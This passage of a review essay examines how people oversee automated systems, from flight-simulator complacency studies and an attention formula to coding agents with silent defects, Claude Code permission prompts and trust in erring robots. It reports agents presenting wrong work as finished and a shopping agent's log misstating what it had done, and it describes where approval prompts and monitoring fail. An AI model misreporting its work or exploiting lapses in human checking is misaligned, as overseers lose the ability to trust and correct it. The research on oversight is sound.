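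| *Meditations* | Faithful | 0.45 | 5.23 |

For the simple stories, people rated the faithful version clearly higher. For Marcus Aurelius, they rated the two versions almost the same, even though the easy one shared very few words with the original, which was on the screen. Mao and colleagues call this an "evaluability gap", meaning that people have access to the source but their judgement of the output does not reflect what it preserved or changed. Automatic measures that compared the texts did detect the difference.

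Participants might have noticed that the easy version left things out and liked it anyway. The researchers asked only for an overall rating, and a reader could reasonably value a clear paraphrase of a 72-word sentence. The experiment also used only two passages of each kind, and different people rated the easy and faithful versions at different times between August 2023 and February 2025, when the public was quickly getting used to AI. The experiment therefore shows that the ratings did not reflect the difference in faithfulness, but it does not show why.

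Even so, these people were reading their own language and had both texts in front of them. Someone who relies on a translation because she can't read the original is in a much worse position. So is a patient who asks a chatbot to put a hospital letter into plain English, because checking the summary would require her to understand the letter she needed help with. Kim's finding about links has the same limit. A link helps if the page settles the question in words the reader can understand, as it might for a date or the rules of a sport, but it helps much less if the page reports a clinical trial.

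### Questioning the chatbot

People can question a conversational system, which is an advantage over a device on the wall such as a thermostat. The Texan who spent months guessing why his Nest thermostat no longer switched to "away" could have asked a talking one, and it might have told him that its sensor detected no movement in the room. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions such as whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado. Participants could send as many messages as they liked. Some asked for sources, and some became suspicious when ChatGPT's answers were inconsistent.

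But people have to think of asking. In the main experiment, participants said they were less likely to ask a follow-up question when Theta's answer came with an explanation or links, and they were more confident in their own answers. A detailed first reply seems to discourage the questions that might expose a mistake. When a software agent works alone for hours, there may be nobody watching to ask questions.

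The reply to a question may not be informative, either. The most natural challenge is "Are you sure?", and Kim and colleagues cite several studies in which language models often changed their answers when challenged. Suppose a chatbot gets 80 out of 100 questions right and backs down 30% of the time when challenged, whether or not it was right. It will abandon 24 correct answers and six wrong ones, so a user who treats backing down as a sign of error will be mistaken in 24 of those 30 cases. If it backed down on only 10% of its correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones, it would abandon eight correct answers and 12 wrong ones, and the challenge would be worth making, but users seldom know which kind of chatbot they have.

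Asking for something that can be checked outside the conversation is more useful. A woman with two medicines could ask a chatbot which part of the leaflet warns against combining them, and then read that part. She could also ask the chatbot the same question in a new conversation, without mentioning the first answer. If the answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong. If they agree, she has learned less, because a model can make the same mistake twice.

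## Why people stop checking automated systems

Checking an automated system by reading a leaflet or asking a chatbot the same question twice takes a minute or two, and someone who has done it fifty times without finding a mistake will probably stop. Checking too rarely is called automation complacency, and most research describes it as ordinary behavior rather than laziness. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) reviews the literature and concludes that attention shifts from the automated task to the tasks people have to do by hand. This happens to experts as well as novices.

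### Three tasks at once

The first experiments to measure this effect used a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people work in 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, participants kept a drifting marker on target by hand and managed the fuel supply while an automated routine monitored the engine gauges for malfunctions. Participants also had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed.

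The researchers varied the routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected. For some participants it stayed high or low throughout, and for others it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with constant reliability caught 33% of the routine's failures, while people with variable reliability caught 82%.

Participants caught nearly every failure when watching the gauges was their only task, whatever the pattern of reliability. They could evidently recognise a failure, so they probably did poorly with three tasks because they didn't look at the gauges often enough.

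Justified trust in a reliable machine cannot be the whole explanation, because the constant group included people whose routine often missed malfunctions. Perhaps each bad spell in the variable condition gave people a new reason to check, while those with a steadily mediocre routine got used to it. Someone who cares for a parent at home is nearly always in a situation like the three-task condition, because cooking, answering the phone and helping the parent out of a chair all take her attention away from the pill dispenser.

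### Moving the gauges to the centre of the screen

In the early experiments, the automated gauges were at the edge of the screen and the manual tasks were in the middle, so people might have missed failures simply because they were looking elsewhere. *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency* (Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, 1997) tested this by putting the automated task in the centre.

Twelve non-pilots each completed four half-hour sessions over two days. The routine always detected 87.5% of malfunctions for six of them and alternated between 87.5% and 56.25% for the other six. In the last 20 minutes of the final session, the researchers switched the routine off to simulate a catastrophic failure. Despite the central position, people still monitored poorly when the routine's reliability was constant, but not when it varied.

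Twelve is a small number, but Merritt and colleagues mention another failed attempt to prevent complacency by centring the display. They also cite eye-tracking studies in which people who missed failures looked at the automated area less than people who caught them. Where people look therefore matters, but putting something in front of them does not ensure they will examine it.

If attention moves from the gauges to other tasks, people who neglect the gauges should do better at tracking or fuel management. Singh and colleagues found no evidence of this trade-off, but with six people in each group, they could easily have missed a small improvement. Participants may also have already been tracking about as well as they could, so extra attention wouldn't have improved their tracking.

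These results weaken the idea that making a system visible is enough to make people oversee it. Participants missed failures even though they knew the routine existed, could see the gauges, and could tell a good reading from a bad one, so none of the three kinds of invisibility applied. People may well oversee visible systems better than hidden ones and still oversee them poorly. A robot that walks around a kitchen will probably hold attention better than a gauge, but its owner can still get used to it, as people get used to a washing machine.

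### A single failure

The routine in these experiments failed repeatedly, but a good commercial product may go months without a serious mistake. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, therefore had the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. One group did all three flight tasks, another only monitored the engine, and a third did a simple visual vigilance task, watching a plain display for a rare signal.

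People doing three tasks were worse at catching the automation's single failure than at catching engine malfunctions without automation. More of them noticed the failure when it happened in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. People who only monitored the engine did equally well in both periods.

The vigilance group also performed worse over time, even though it had no other task. Competing tasks therefore cannot explain every lapse, and people can apparently lose attention just because a display is dull enough. A monitoring centre can free its operators from other tasks, but their attention may still lapse if almost nothing happens on their screens.

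### Is complacency a scientific concept?

Some researchers think "complacency" explains nothing. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, used it as their main example of a folk model, an everyday idea that passes for a scientific one. They argued that folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking the problem into measurable parts, that no observation could prove them wrong, and that people readily apply them to situations they were never meant for.

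An accident investigator may write that a pilot missed a warning because he was complacent. If the only sign of complacency is the missed warning, the explanation is circular. In *The danger of losing situation awareness*, Dekker (2015) made the same objection to a later model that linked complacency to biased attention and to losing track of the situation.

Merritt and colleagues also consider it circular to infer complacency from a missed error. As an alternative, they describe comparing how often a person checks with how often it would be best to check. By this definition, someone who checks at the right rate but misses a failure was unlucky, while someone who never checks may be complacent even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

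Skipping checks can save time when errors are quick to fix, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that one in 20 of a system's outputs is wrong, and that a check takes one minute and reveals 60% of errors. If an undetected error takes 20 minutes to put right, the average check saves 0.05 × 0.6 × 20 = 0.6 minutes, less than the minute it takes. If an error takes 200 minutes to put right, the average check saves six minutes and is worth making. It would then be sensible to leave a shopping list unchecked but complacent to do the same with a week's pills.

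Outside a laboratory, few people know a system's error rate or the consequences of a mistake, so the definition is hard to apply. Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism is therefore strongest against accident reports and casual uses of the word. It is much weaker against the experiments, because the researchers set the reliability themselves and counted the failures that people caught. The difference between 33% and 82% needs an explanation regardless of which term is used.

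### A formula for where people look

The psychologist Christopher Wickens and his colleagues developed a model of attention that breaks the problem into measurable parts. It is called SEEV, for salience, effort, expectancy and value. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, built it into a NASA program that simulates pilots and other operators. Its formula is:

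P(AOI) = s × S − ef × EF + ex × EX + v × V

P(AOI) is the probability that a person attends to an area of interest, such as an instrument or a window. The capital letters on the right stand for properties of that area, and the lowercase letters are weights that set how much each property matters.

*Salience* (S) is how strongly an event catches the eye. Gore and colleagues score it from 1, for a change that does not make anything brighter, to 4, for flashing. *Effort* (EF) is the work of moving one's gaze, and is the only term that reduces attention. They score it as the angle between the current point of gaze and the new area, divided by 90 degrees, with a maximum of 1.

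*Expectancy* (EX) is how often a person expects something new to appear in an area, from 0 for never to 1 for often. A pilot in turbulence keeps looking at the horizon indicator because it moves constantly, but has little reason to watch the altimeter during a steady descent. *Value* (V) is how much the information matters. The analyst multiplies each task's importance by the area's relevance to that task, then adds the results. In one example, avoiding a collision has an importance of 0.8 and keeping speed and heading 0.2. The front window has a relevance of 0.6 to the first task and 0.1 to the second, so its value is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. The main flight display is relevant only to speed and heading, and its value is 0.08.

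The model may explain why a central display did not prevent complacency. Moving the gauges reduced the effort of checking them but did not change expectancy or value. People used to a steady routine still did not expect to learn anything by looking. Alternating reliability probably gave them a reason to expect that they would.

Wickens, Sebok and colleagues found that the SEEV model's predictions of how pilots divided their attention in a realistic Boeing 747 cockpit correlated at 0.85 with what the pilots did. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) set out to test an extended version of the model on 25 studies of pilots who missed unexpected events. But pilots learn where and when to look, so the model may predict attention less well in a kitchen.

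With this caution, we can apply the model to the three forms of AI. Suppose a woman is making lunch while an AI system manages her father's medicine. In the first version, a humanoid sorts pills at a counter 45 degrees to her side. In the second, she is discussing the pills with a chatbot on a tablet in front of her. In the third, the ambient version, software adjusts an automatic dispenser, and she can see what it has done only in an app on a phone behind her. The values below are illustrative. All the weights are 1, and salience is divided by 4 so that its maximum is 1, like that of the other terms.

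| System | Salience | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid sorting pills | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.92 |
| Chatbot on a tablet | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.59 |
| Ambient software with an app | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 | −0.33 |

These scores rank the systems, but they are not probabilities, since a probability can't be negative or exceed 1. The woman will look at the humanoid most and the app least, although her father's medicine is equally important in all three cases. When the conversation with the chatbot ends, the chatbot's expectancy falls to zero and its score falls to 0.92.

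A flashing alert on the phone would raise the ambient system's salience to 1 and its score to 0.67. But the software can alert people only to problems it has detected, so the phone won't flash if the software has misread the prescription or lost its connection.

The humanoid's high score overstates how well the woman would notice an error. She watches its arms because they move, but an error would be in the number of pills in a box, which sits still on the counter. If the model treated the arms and the box as separate areas, the arms would account for most of the robot's advantage.

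### The arithmetic of missed errors

Looking at a system's output and recognising what is wrong with it are different achievements, and a short formula keeps them apart. Suppose a system makes 10 errors a day. A person checks a share *q* of its outputs and recognises a share *d* of the errors among those she checks. She catches 10*qd* errors, and the number that pass is:

10(1 − *qd*)

If a reviewer checks half of a system's outputs and recognises 60% of the errors in them, she catches three in every ten errors. This calculation assumes that errors are as common in the outputs she checks as in the rest. A reviewer who knows where the system tends to go wrong can catch more by checking there.

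Form could affect *q* and *d* separately, even in opposite directions. The values in this table are invented to show how.

| Who checks what | *q* | *d* | Errors that pass, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner with a humanoid | 0.80 | 0.30 | 7.6 |
| User with a chatbot | 0.40 | 0.50 | 8.0 |
| Resident with ambient software | 0.05 | 0.80 | 9.6 |
| Trained office with the same ambient software | 0.90 | 0.80 | 2.8 |

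The humanoid's owner looks at most of what it does, so looking at everything would catch only 0.6 more errors each day. Learning to recognise twice as many of the errors she looks at would catch another 2.4. Recognising more errors (a higher *d*) would help the resident very little while she opens the app for only one output in 20. The trained office uses the same software as the resident, and its staff recognise errors no better than she does, but they let far fewer pass because checking is somebody's job.

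Participants in the flight simulations missed failures mainly because they checked too rarely (low *q*). They recognised nearly every failure when monitoring was their only task, so *d* was close to 1, and the 33% detection rate when they had three tasks implies that they checked roughly a third of the time. Doing three tasks may also have made each check more superficial, which would have lowered *d* too.

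People often say that they do check AI-generated text and code. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 Americans and found high awareness of AI mistakes. Many reported checking, for example by comparing the output with other online sources. But such answers provide evidence about *q* at best, and little about *d*.

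In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured both. They had 36 people do six short Python programming tasks with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code by itself. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied checks in two, and contained a silent defect, one that passed the checks, in the other two. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

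In one task, the agent wrote code that added up a club member's charges but ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example would not.

Of the 71 tasks with a silent defect and usable results, 65 received some checking beyond the compulsory check, so *q* was 0.92. In 23 of these, the checking was generic, such as asking the agent to "check" its code. In 40, participants examined a specific risk. These specific checks produced evidence of the defect in 35 tasks, but in five of those 35 the participant did not realise what the evidence meant. Two more participants found the defect by other routes, so it was recognised in 32 of the 65 checked tasks, which makes *d* about 0.49.

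At these rates, participants would fail to recognise 5.5 out of 10 silent defects. If everyone had checked, with the same success rate, they would still have missed 5.1. If every check had exposed the defect and every participant had understood the result, they would have missed fewer than one. Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 defects they did recognise.

People who missed a defect were usually confident that the code met all the requirements, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 such tasks. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on these tasks, compared with 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect. Programming skill helped people fix defects, but experience with AI agents did not. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects, while beginners fixed 17%.

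After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. In the second half, they checked no more often, but they recognised 54% of the silent defects through targeted checks, up from 31%. Practice could explain some of this improvement.

A visible failure also made people more careful, though perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. The pattern resembles the 1993 result, in which people stayed alert when their automation had repeated periods of poor performance.

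Short exercises with planted defects may not show how people check automated systems on a normal working day. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) criticize empirical research on overseeing AI for relying largely on artificial verification tasks. People at work care more about the result than participants in an exercise do, but they also have more to do and haven't been told to expect an evaluation.

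### From the chat window to the background

A software agent can change form in the middle of a task, from conversational AI to something close to ambient AI. A user types a request into a chat window, and the agent works out of sight, opening web pages or editing files. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that most agents at the time ran from start to finish by themselves, and users inspected only the final result.

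People seem to want to do other things while an AI system works. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI before their experiment, and one described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology firm used an agent that operates a web browser. Eight of them wanted to leave it running, do something else and come back to review the results. That would put them in the condition in which Parasuraman's participants did badly, with other tasks to do while the automation ran.

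Users who come back after the agent has finished have to reconstruct its work from a log. Grunde-McLaughlin's participants could read descriptions of each step and look at screenshots, but many found the record long and repetitive. One participant had the agent order a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. In another task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. A person supervised the agent, but ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer.

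The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with another 12 people, the display helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than people with the old display. Users might check more often if checking is faster, which would raise *q*, but the test found no sign that the display raised *d*.

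Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. Reading a log can encourage this mistake because the log, like a chatbot's explanation of its own answer, comes from the system being checked. If a shopping agent leaves out an item, for example, the user can find the omission only by opening the cart.

At the beginning of 2026, most uses of agents were still short enough to watch. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Half of the agent's turns (its work between a user's instruction and its next stop) took less than about 45 seconds. The length of the longest one in a thousand turns nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. By August, Anthropic was describing newer models as practical to leave running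 for hours.

### Permission prompts

One way to keep people involved is to make the agent ask before it acts. Claude Code originally required the user to approve each command by default. A permission prompt is hard to overlook because it appears in the window where the person is working, and the agent can't continue until she responds.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these prompts. That figure does not prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% if only one command in a hundred were dangerous. The same users rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans, so they do object when asked about something larger. They also have more reasons to reject a plan, because it can be safe and still not be what they wanted.

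Better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each tester's session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

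The decline fits Molloy and Parasuraman's finding that people miss more as a session goes on. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study compares different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. The testers were also not working on their own projects, where they would have had something to lose. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it used the study to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check. Even so, 13.6% is very low for a warning in the middle of the screen. In SEEV's terms, the prompt is salient and takes no effort to look at, but someone who has just approved 50 harmless commands does not expect the next one to be different.

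Developers who review a coding agent's code carefully may still pay little attention to its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Reviewing the code does not make up for this, because an action can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished program.

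Developers in the survey who were aware of security or privacy problems approved actions without close review more often than those who were not. This may be because heavy users encounter more problems and also face more prompts. Most respondents said that agents reduced their workload, but many found supervising them mentally demanding, which could also explain why they review less closely. Because the data are self-reported and people are unlikely to exaggerate their own carelessness, the true figure could be higher than 61%.

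### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Experienced users of Claude Code rely less on manual approval and interrupt the agent more often. In the February analysis, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for those with 750 sessions. People with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, while experienced users did so in about 9%.

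Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people oversee the agent. Beginners approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This explanation is plausible, and the experienced users' approach may be a better use of attention than clicking through prompts. In a sample of interruptions, people most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% of interruptions occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

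An interruption rate alone does not show what share of errors people catch, because that also depends on how many errors the agent makes. Suppose that beginners give the agent easy work that needs correcting in 10% of turns, while experienced users give it hard work that needs correcting in 30%. If every interruption is justified, beginners who interrupt 5% of turns catch half of the problems, and experienced users who interrupt 9% catch fewer than a third. This example is hypothetical, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on more challenging tasks. Researchers would have to count the errors that nobody interrupted to know which group catches a larger share.

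Human involvement also falls as tasks become more complex. Anthropic estimated that, among developers who build their own products on its models, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic used one of its models to make these estimates, and the model tended to count human involvement where there was none, so both figures are probably too high.

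The agent can also ask a question, which gets the attention of someone who has stopped watching. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. But an agent asks only when it detects some uncertainty, and the agents in Dissanayake's silent-defect tasks and the aquarium task delivered their wrong answers as finished work.

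## Where people look and how they react when a robot errs

Many robot errors are visible as they happen. An arm reaches towards the wrong shelf, or a robot hands over a pink part when the plan calls for a grey one. Someone nearby can catch the error if she is looking in the right place and takes in what she sees. According to the attention model described earlier, movement should attract her gaze. The robot's face may attract it too, though the face is rarely the part that makes the mistake.

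### Decorative eyes and predictive eyes

Much of the evidence concerns collaborative robots, or cobots, industrial machines that work next to people without a safety fence. Some have a screen above the arm that can display eyes. In an experiment by Onnasch and Hildebrandt (2021), people worked with either a humanlike version of a one-armed cobot called Sawyer, which had eyes, or a plain version. The humanlike version drew their gaze away from the areas that mattered for the task. It did not increase their trust, and after a failure their behaviour became less trusting more quickly than with the plain version.

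In *The robot eyes don't have it*, Pilacinski, Pinto and colleagues (2023) put 38 people in virtual reality opposite Baxter, a two-armed collaborative robot that passed them a tool 40 times. When Baxter's screen showed eyes, people rated their trust in it only 0.07 points higher on a five-point scale, and they took longer to complete the task, though the time difference was barely statistically significant. Their pupils were also smaller, which the researchers take as a sign of less comfort, although pupils also respond to interest and mental effort.

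Baxter's eyes followed its hand, so people learned nothing from them that the hand didn't already show. Eyes can also move before the hand does. A cook usually looks at the salt before reaching for it, which gives anyone beside her a moment to get out of the way. Onnasch, Schweidler and Schmidt (2023) warn in *The potential of robot eyes as predictive cues in HRI* (human-robot interaction) that eyes unrelated to a robot's movement may distract people, but they think eyes that point to its next target could help.

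They tested this idea with 39 people and pictures of eyes on a monitor, without a robot. The eyes turned in one direction, and 0.42 seconds later a small letter appeared, usually where they were pointing. When the letter appeared where the signal pointed, people identified it in about 0.64 seconds with one simple drawing of eyes, 0.68 seconds with another, 0.69 seconds with arrows and 0.72 seconds with a photograph of human eyes. People were significantly faster with the drawings than with the photograph, but the experiment did not establish that the drawings were better than arrows. When the signal pointed to the wrong place, people took about 0.14 seconds longer on average.

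### When the eyes point the wrong way

A robot with predictive eyes can make a new kind of error, where its eyes point to one place and its arm goes to another. Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch (2025), in *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, tested how people respond to this with a real Sawyer robot. Its arm moved to one of six coloured squares, and 42 participants tried to predict which one as early as possible. Its screen showed eyes, arrows or nothing. Participants who saw eyes looked at the correct square almost half a second sooner than those who saw a blank screen, but they did not answer any faster.

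In two of the 38 trials, the eyes or arrows pointed to the wrong square. Only nine of the 28 people shown these false signals noticed them. Eleven participants reported a fault in the arm because it did not always move in a straight line, although it was working correctly. One thought it was "faking" a movement towards the wrong square. Average trust fell after the first set of trials, which contained no errors, and rose after the set with the false signals, probably because people had got used to the arm.

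The researchers had not told participants what the eyes and arrows meant. In two further experiments with 42 people each, reported in *Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust* (Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch, 2026), they explained the signals, demonstrated them in advance and made them easier to read. This time, people with eyes on the screen predicted the target sooner than people with a blank screen, by up to 0.9 seconds in one experiment and 0.7 seconds in the other. Of the 56 people who saw false signals, 47 noticed them. Because the researchers changed several things at once, it is not clear which change made the error easier to notice.

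After the two false signals, people took longer to answer, and for the next six trials the eyes no longer gave them a significant advantage. They also looked at the arm for longer at a time. This is a sensible check, because the arm's movement shows where it is going even if the eyes are wrong.

The table shows average trust, from 1 to 5, in the first and second experiments.

| Screen | Before the false signals | After them | After 12 more correct trials |
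|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 3.75, 3.82 | 2.36, 2.54 | 3.39, 3.36 |
| Arrows | 4.14, 3.96 | 3.18, 3.14 | 3.93, 3.93 |
| Blank | 3.75, 3.64 | 3.89, 3.79 | 3.96, 3.64 |

Trust in the robot fell a long way even though its signals had been right 24 times out of 26, but trust had largely recovered by the end. It fell somewhat further when the robot signalled with eyes than with arrows. However, the main statistical test also included the group with a blank screen, so the test does not show that wrong signals damage trust more when they come from eyes than from arrows.

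### Checking circuit boards after a robot

People can also look in the right place and still miss an error. Cymek and colleagues (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had students search images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Some worked alone, while others double-checked boards that an industrial arm called Panda had supposedly inspected, with red marks around the defects it had found. Participants saw each image clearly only through a small square that they moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board they examined.

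The 42 students in the final analysis each saw 320 images with 96 defects in total, which took about 90 minutes. Panda marked the defects correctly in the first three-quarters of the images, then left five of the last 24 defects unmarked. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, while people checking after Panda found 3.3.

People working alone and people checking after Panda both uncovered roughly nine-tenths of each board image, and both sped up from about 19 seconds per image at the start to about 11 seconds by the end. The two groups also gave similar ratings of their own effort and sense of responsibility. In the formula for missed errors given earlier, the share of output people checked (*q*) was about the same in both groups, but the share of errors they recognised (*d*) was about 0.85 for people working alone and 0.66 for those checking after Panda.

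Cymek and colleagues had expected social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a team than alone. They suggest that people kept moving the square but paid less attention to what it revealed. In earlier research they cite, most pilots looked at the display of their autopilot's mode but didn't notice that the mode was wrong for the situation.

Practice could also explain the difference. By the last quarter, people working alone had spent about an hour finding defects without help, while those in the team had seen a red mark around every defect. The statistical evidence is not strong either. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, which can detect only worse performance in the team. A two-sided test would give about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

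The experiment reveals little about the effect of a robot's body. Participants watched the Panda robot briefly at the start and could hear it moving, but it stood behind a partition while they worked. They saw its marks and a picture of it on the screen. A third group that received the same marks from ordinary software would have shown whether the robot made any difference.

Double-checking Panda's work was still much better than having a person inspect the boards alone. People working alone missed about 19 of the 96 defects. If the people who checked Panda's work kept all of its correct marks, there were fewer than two defects per person that both they and Panda missed. If they had been as attentive as the people who worked alone, there would have been fewer than one.

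### Understandable and baffling faults

According to the "easy-error" hypothesis, people who notice a machine's error lose more trust in it if they find the task easy than if they might have made the same mistake themselves.

In *The Effect of Anthropomorphism and Failure Comprehensibility on Human-Robot Trust* (Roesler and Onnasch, 2020), a Sawyer robot handed 44 people boxes of Lego bricks, which it had supposedly inspected, to assemble into a model circuit board. Two of the 16 boxes contained a brick of the wrong colour. Some participants got a light grey brick instead of a dark grey one, and others got a pink one. Participants found the error with the pink brick harder to understand, but it did not reduce trust any more than the error with the light grey one. Average trust fell from 80 to 73 out of 100 after the errors.

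In *Anthropomorphic framing and failure comprehensibility influence different facets of trust* (Roesler, 2023), 51 people solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle under a robot's direction. Players move a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Participants compared the robot's instructions with a printed solution and pressed an emergency button when they differed. The robot eventually told them to put a disk in a wrong but permitted position, or to put a larger disk on a smaller one.

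Average trust fell from 85 to 64 out of 100, with no significant difference between the two faults. Breaking the rules lowered people's ratings of the robot's purpose, meaning its apparent motives and intentions. Participants did not find one fault significantly more understandable than the other, so this was a weak test of the easy-error hypothesis. Roesler also recruited fewer people than planned.

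The drop in trust may have been too large for the evidence. The four-disk puzzle takes at least 15 moves, and participants had completed it three times without an error before the fault. The robot had therefore given at least 45 correct instructions and one wrong one, a success rate of about 98%, but participants rated its reliability at 66 out of 100. That gap is large, although participants may not have meant the rating as a percentage of correct moves, and an unexplained fault is a reason to expect more faults.

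Lower trust did not visibly lead to more checking in the Lego experiment. The time people took to assemble and check a board had fallen by more than a quarter before the faults, and it did not rise afterwards. People were probably getting faster at assembling the bricks with practice, which could have hidden some extra checking. But a manager who saw only the trust ratings might wrongly conclude that the workers had become more careful.

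A humanlike presentation had mixed effects. In the Lego experiment, some people met a robot with eyes, introduced as a colleague named Tom, while others met a plain tool with the manufacturer's logo on its screen. The first group rated Tom's reliability at 74 out of 100 and the second rated the tool's at 83, although both performed identically. In their meta-analysis, Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch found human likeness most consistently helpful in social jobs, and handing over bricks is not a social job.

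In the puzzle experiment, the robot looked the same to both groups and only its description differed. One group was told it was "Paul", a colleague with humanlike characteristics, and the other that it was a tool called PR-5. Both groups trusted it about equally, but the group told about Paul felt they better understood how it worked, even though they had no more information about this than the other group. People who wrongly believe they understand a robot may see less need to find out why it failed.

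### An expressive robot that interrupts

The robots in these experiments made mistakes in physical tasks, but Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, studied one that behaved badly in conversation. Fifty men each spent about two and a half hours in a laboratory, where they talked with the humanoid robot Pepper, which a hidden person operated from a script. For half the men, Pepper made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said "uh-huh" while listening, while for the others it spoke the same lines but stayed motionless.

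In Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, each man had three interactions with Pepper, each beginning with a four-minute chat about a subject such as travel or music. He then imagined being stranded on a desert island and chose the most useful of three items, and Pepper argued for a different one. Finally, he ranked five paintings, heard Pepper's criticism and could change his ranking.

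Pepper behaved well in the first two interactions. In the third, it made irrelevant remarks, gave illogical reasons for its choices, interrupted the men and asked them to repeat themselves. Its influence, measured by how often the men changed a decision to match its suggestion, fell by more than half. Their reported trust fell sharply whether or not Pepper was expressive.

The researchers also measured brain activity with a sensor on the forehead and the hormone oxytocin in saliva. When the expressive Pepper made errors, activity rose in two regions at the front of the brain, one that helps people monitor uncertainty and broken expectations and another that helps them infer what somebody else intends. The two regions also worked together more closely. Men with a stronger connection between them tended to have higher oxytocin. Those with higher oxytocin tended to trust the robot less, and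 those who trusted it less tended to be less influenced by it in their choices. The researchers found this full series of associations only with the expressive robot.

Oxytocin accompanied distrust, although it is better known for its role in bonding. The researchers think it was a sign of vigilance. Four of them argue in *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026) that an error by a motionless robot looks mechanical, while people judge the same error by an expressive robot much as they would judge a person's behaviour.

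This chain is uncertain because it rests on exploratory analyses of about 25 men per group. The analyses found correlations, which do not prove that oxytocin caused the loss of trust. When Topoglu and colleagues ran further analyses with the order of good and bad behaviour balanced, they found only slight support for the pattern.

Accounts of the main result also differ. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust fell faster and further with the expressive version of Pepper. Ayaz and colleagues write that errors damaged trust and influence with both versions, and that expressiveness changed how people's brains handled the errors. The evidence that expressiveness changed the brain's response is therefore clearer than the evidence that it made people lose more trust in Pepper.

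Pepper's loss of influence could have causes that aren't social. Its arguments in the third interaction were illogical, and bad arguments should persuade people less than good ones. The men may also have been tired or bored by then. Ranking paintings is a matter of taste, so the researchers could count how often Pepper changed a man's mind but not how often its advice led him to a wrong answer.

### Better vigilance or misplaced suspicion

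These reactions could help or harm oversight. An expressive robot may make errors easier to notice because people have a lifetime of practice at noticing when someone in a conversation behaves oddly. Topoglu and colleagues recorded activity in brain regions that respond to broken expectations, which fits this interpretation. But people might also be reacting to bad manners, which are little evidence of whether a robot can sort pills.

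Suppose a care robot gives a woman 100 reminders about her medicine, 10 of them wrong, and interrupts her or rambles during 20 of the 100. She checks only those 20. If the same software fault often causes both problems, she might check eight of the wrong reminders. If the problems are unrelated, she will on average check only two of the wrong reminders and accept the other eight.

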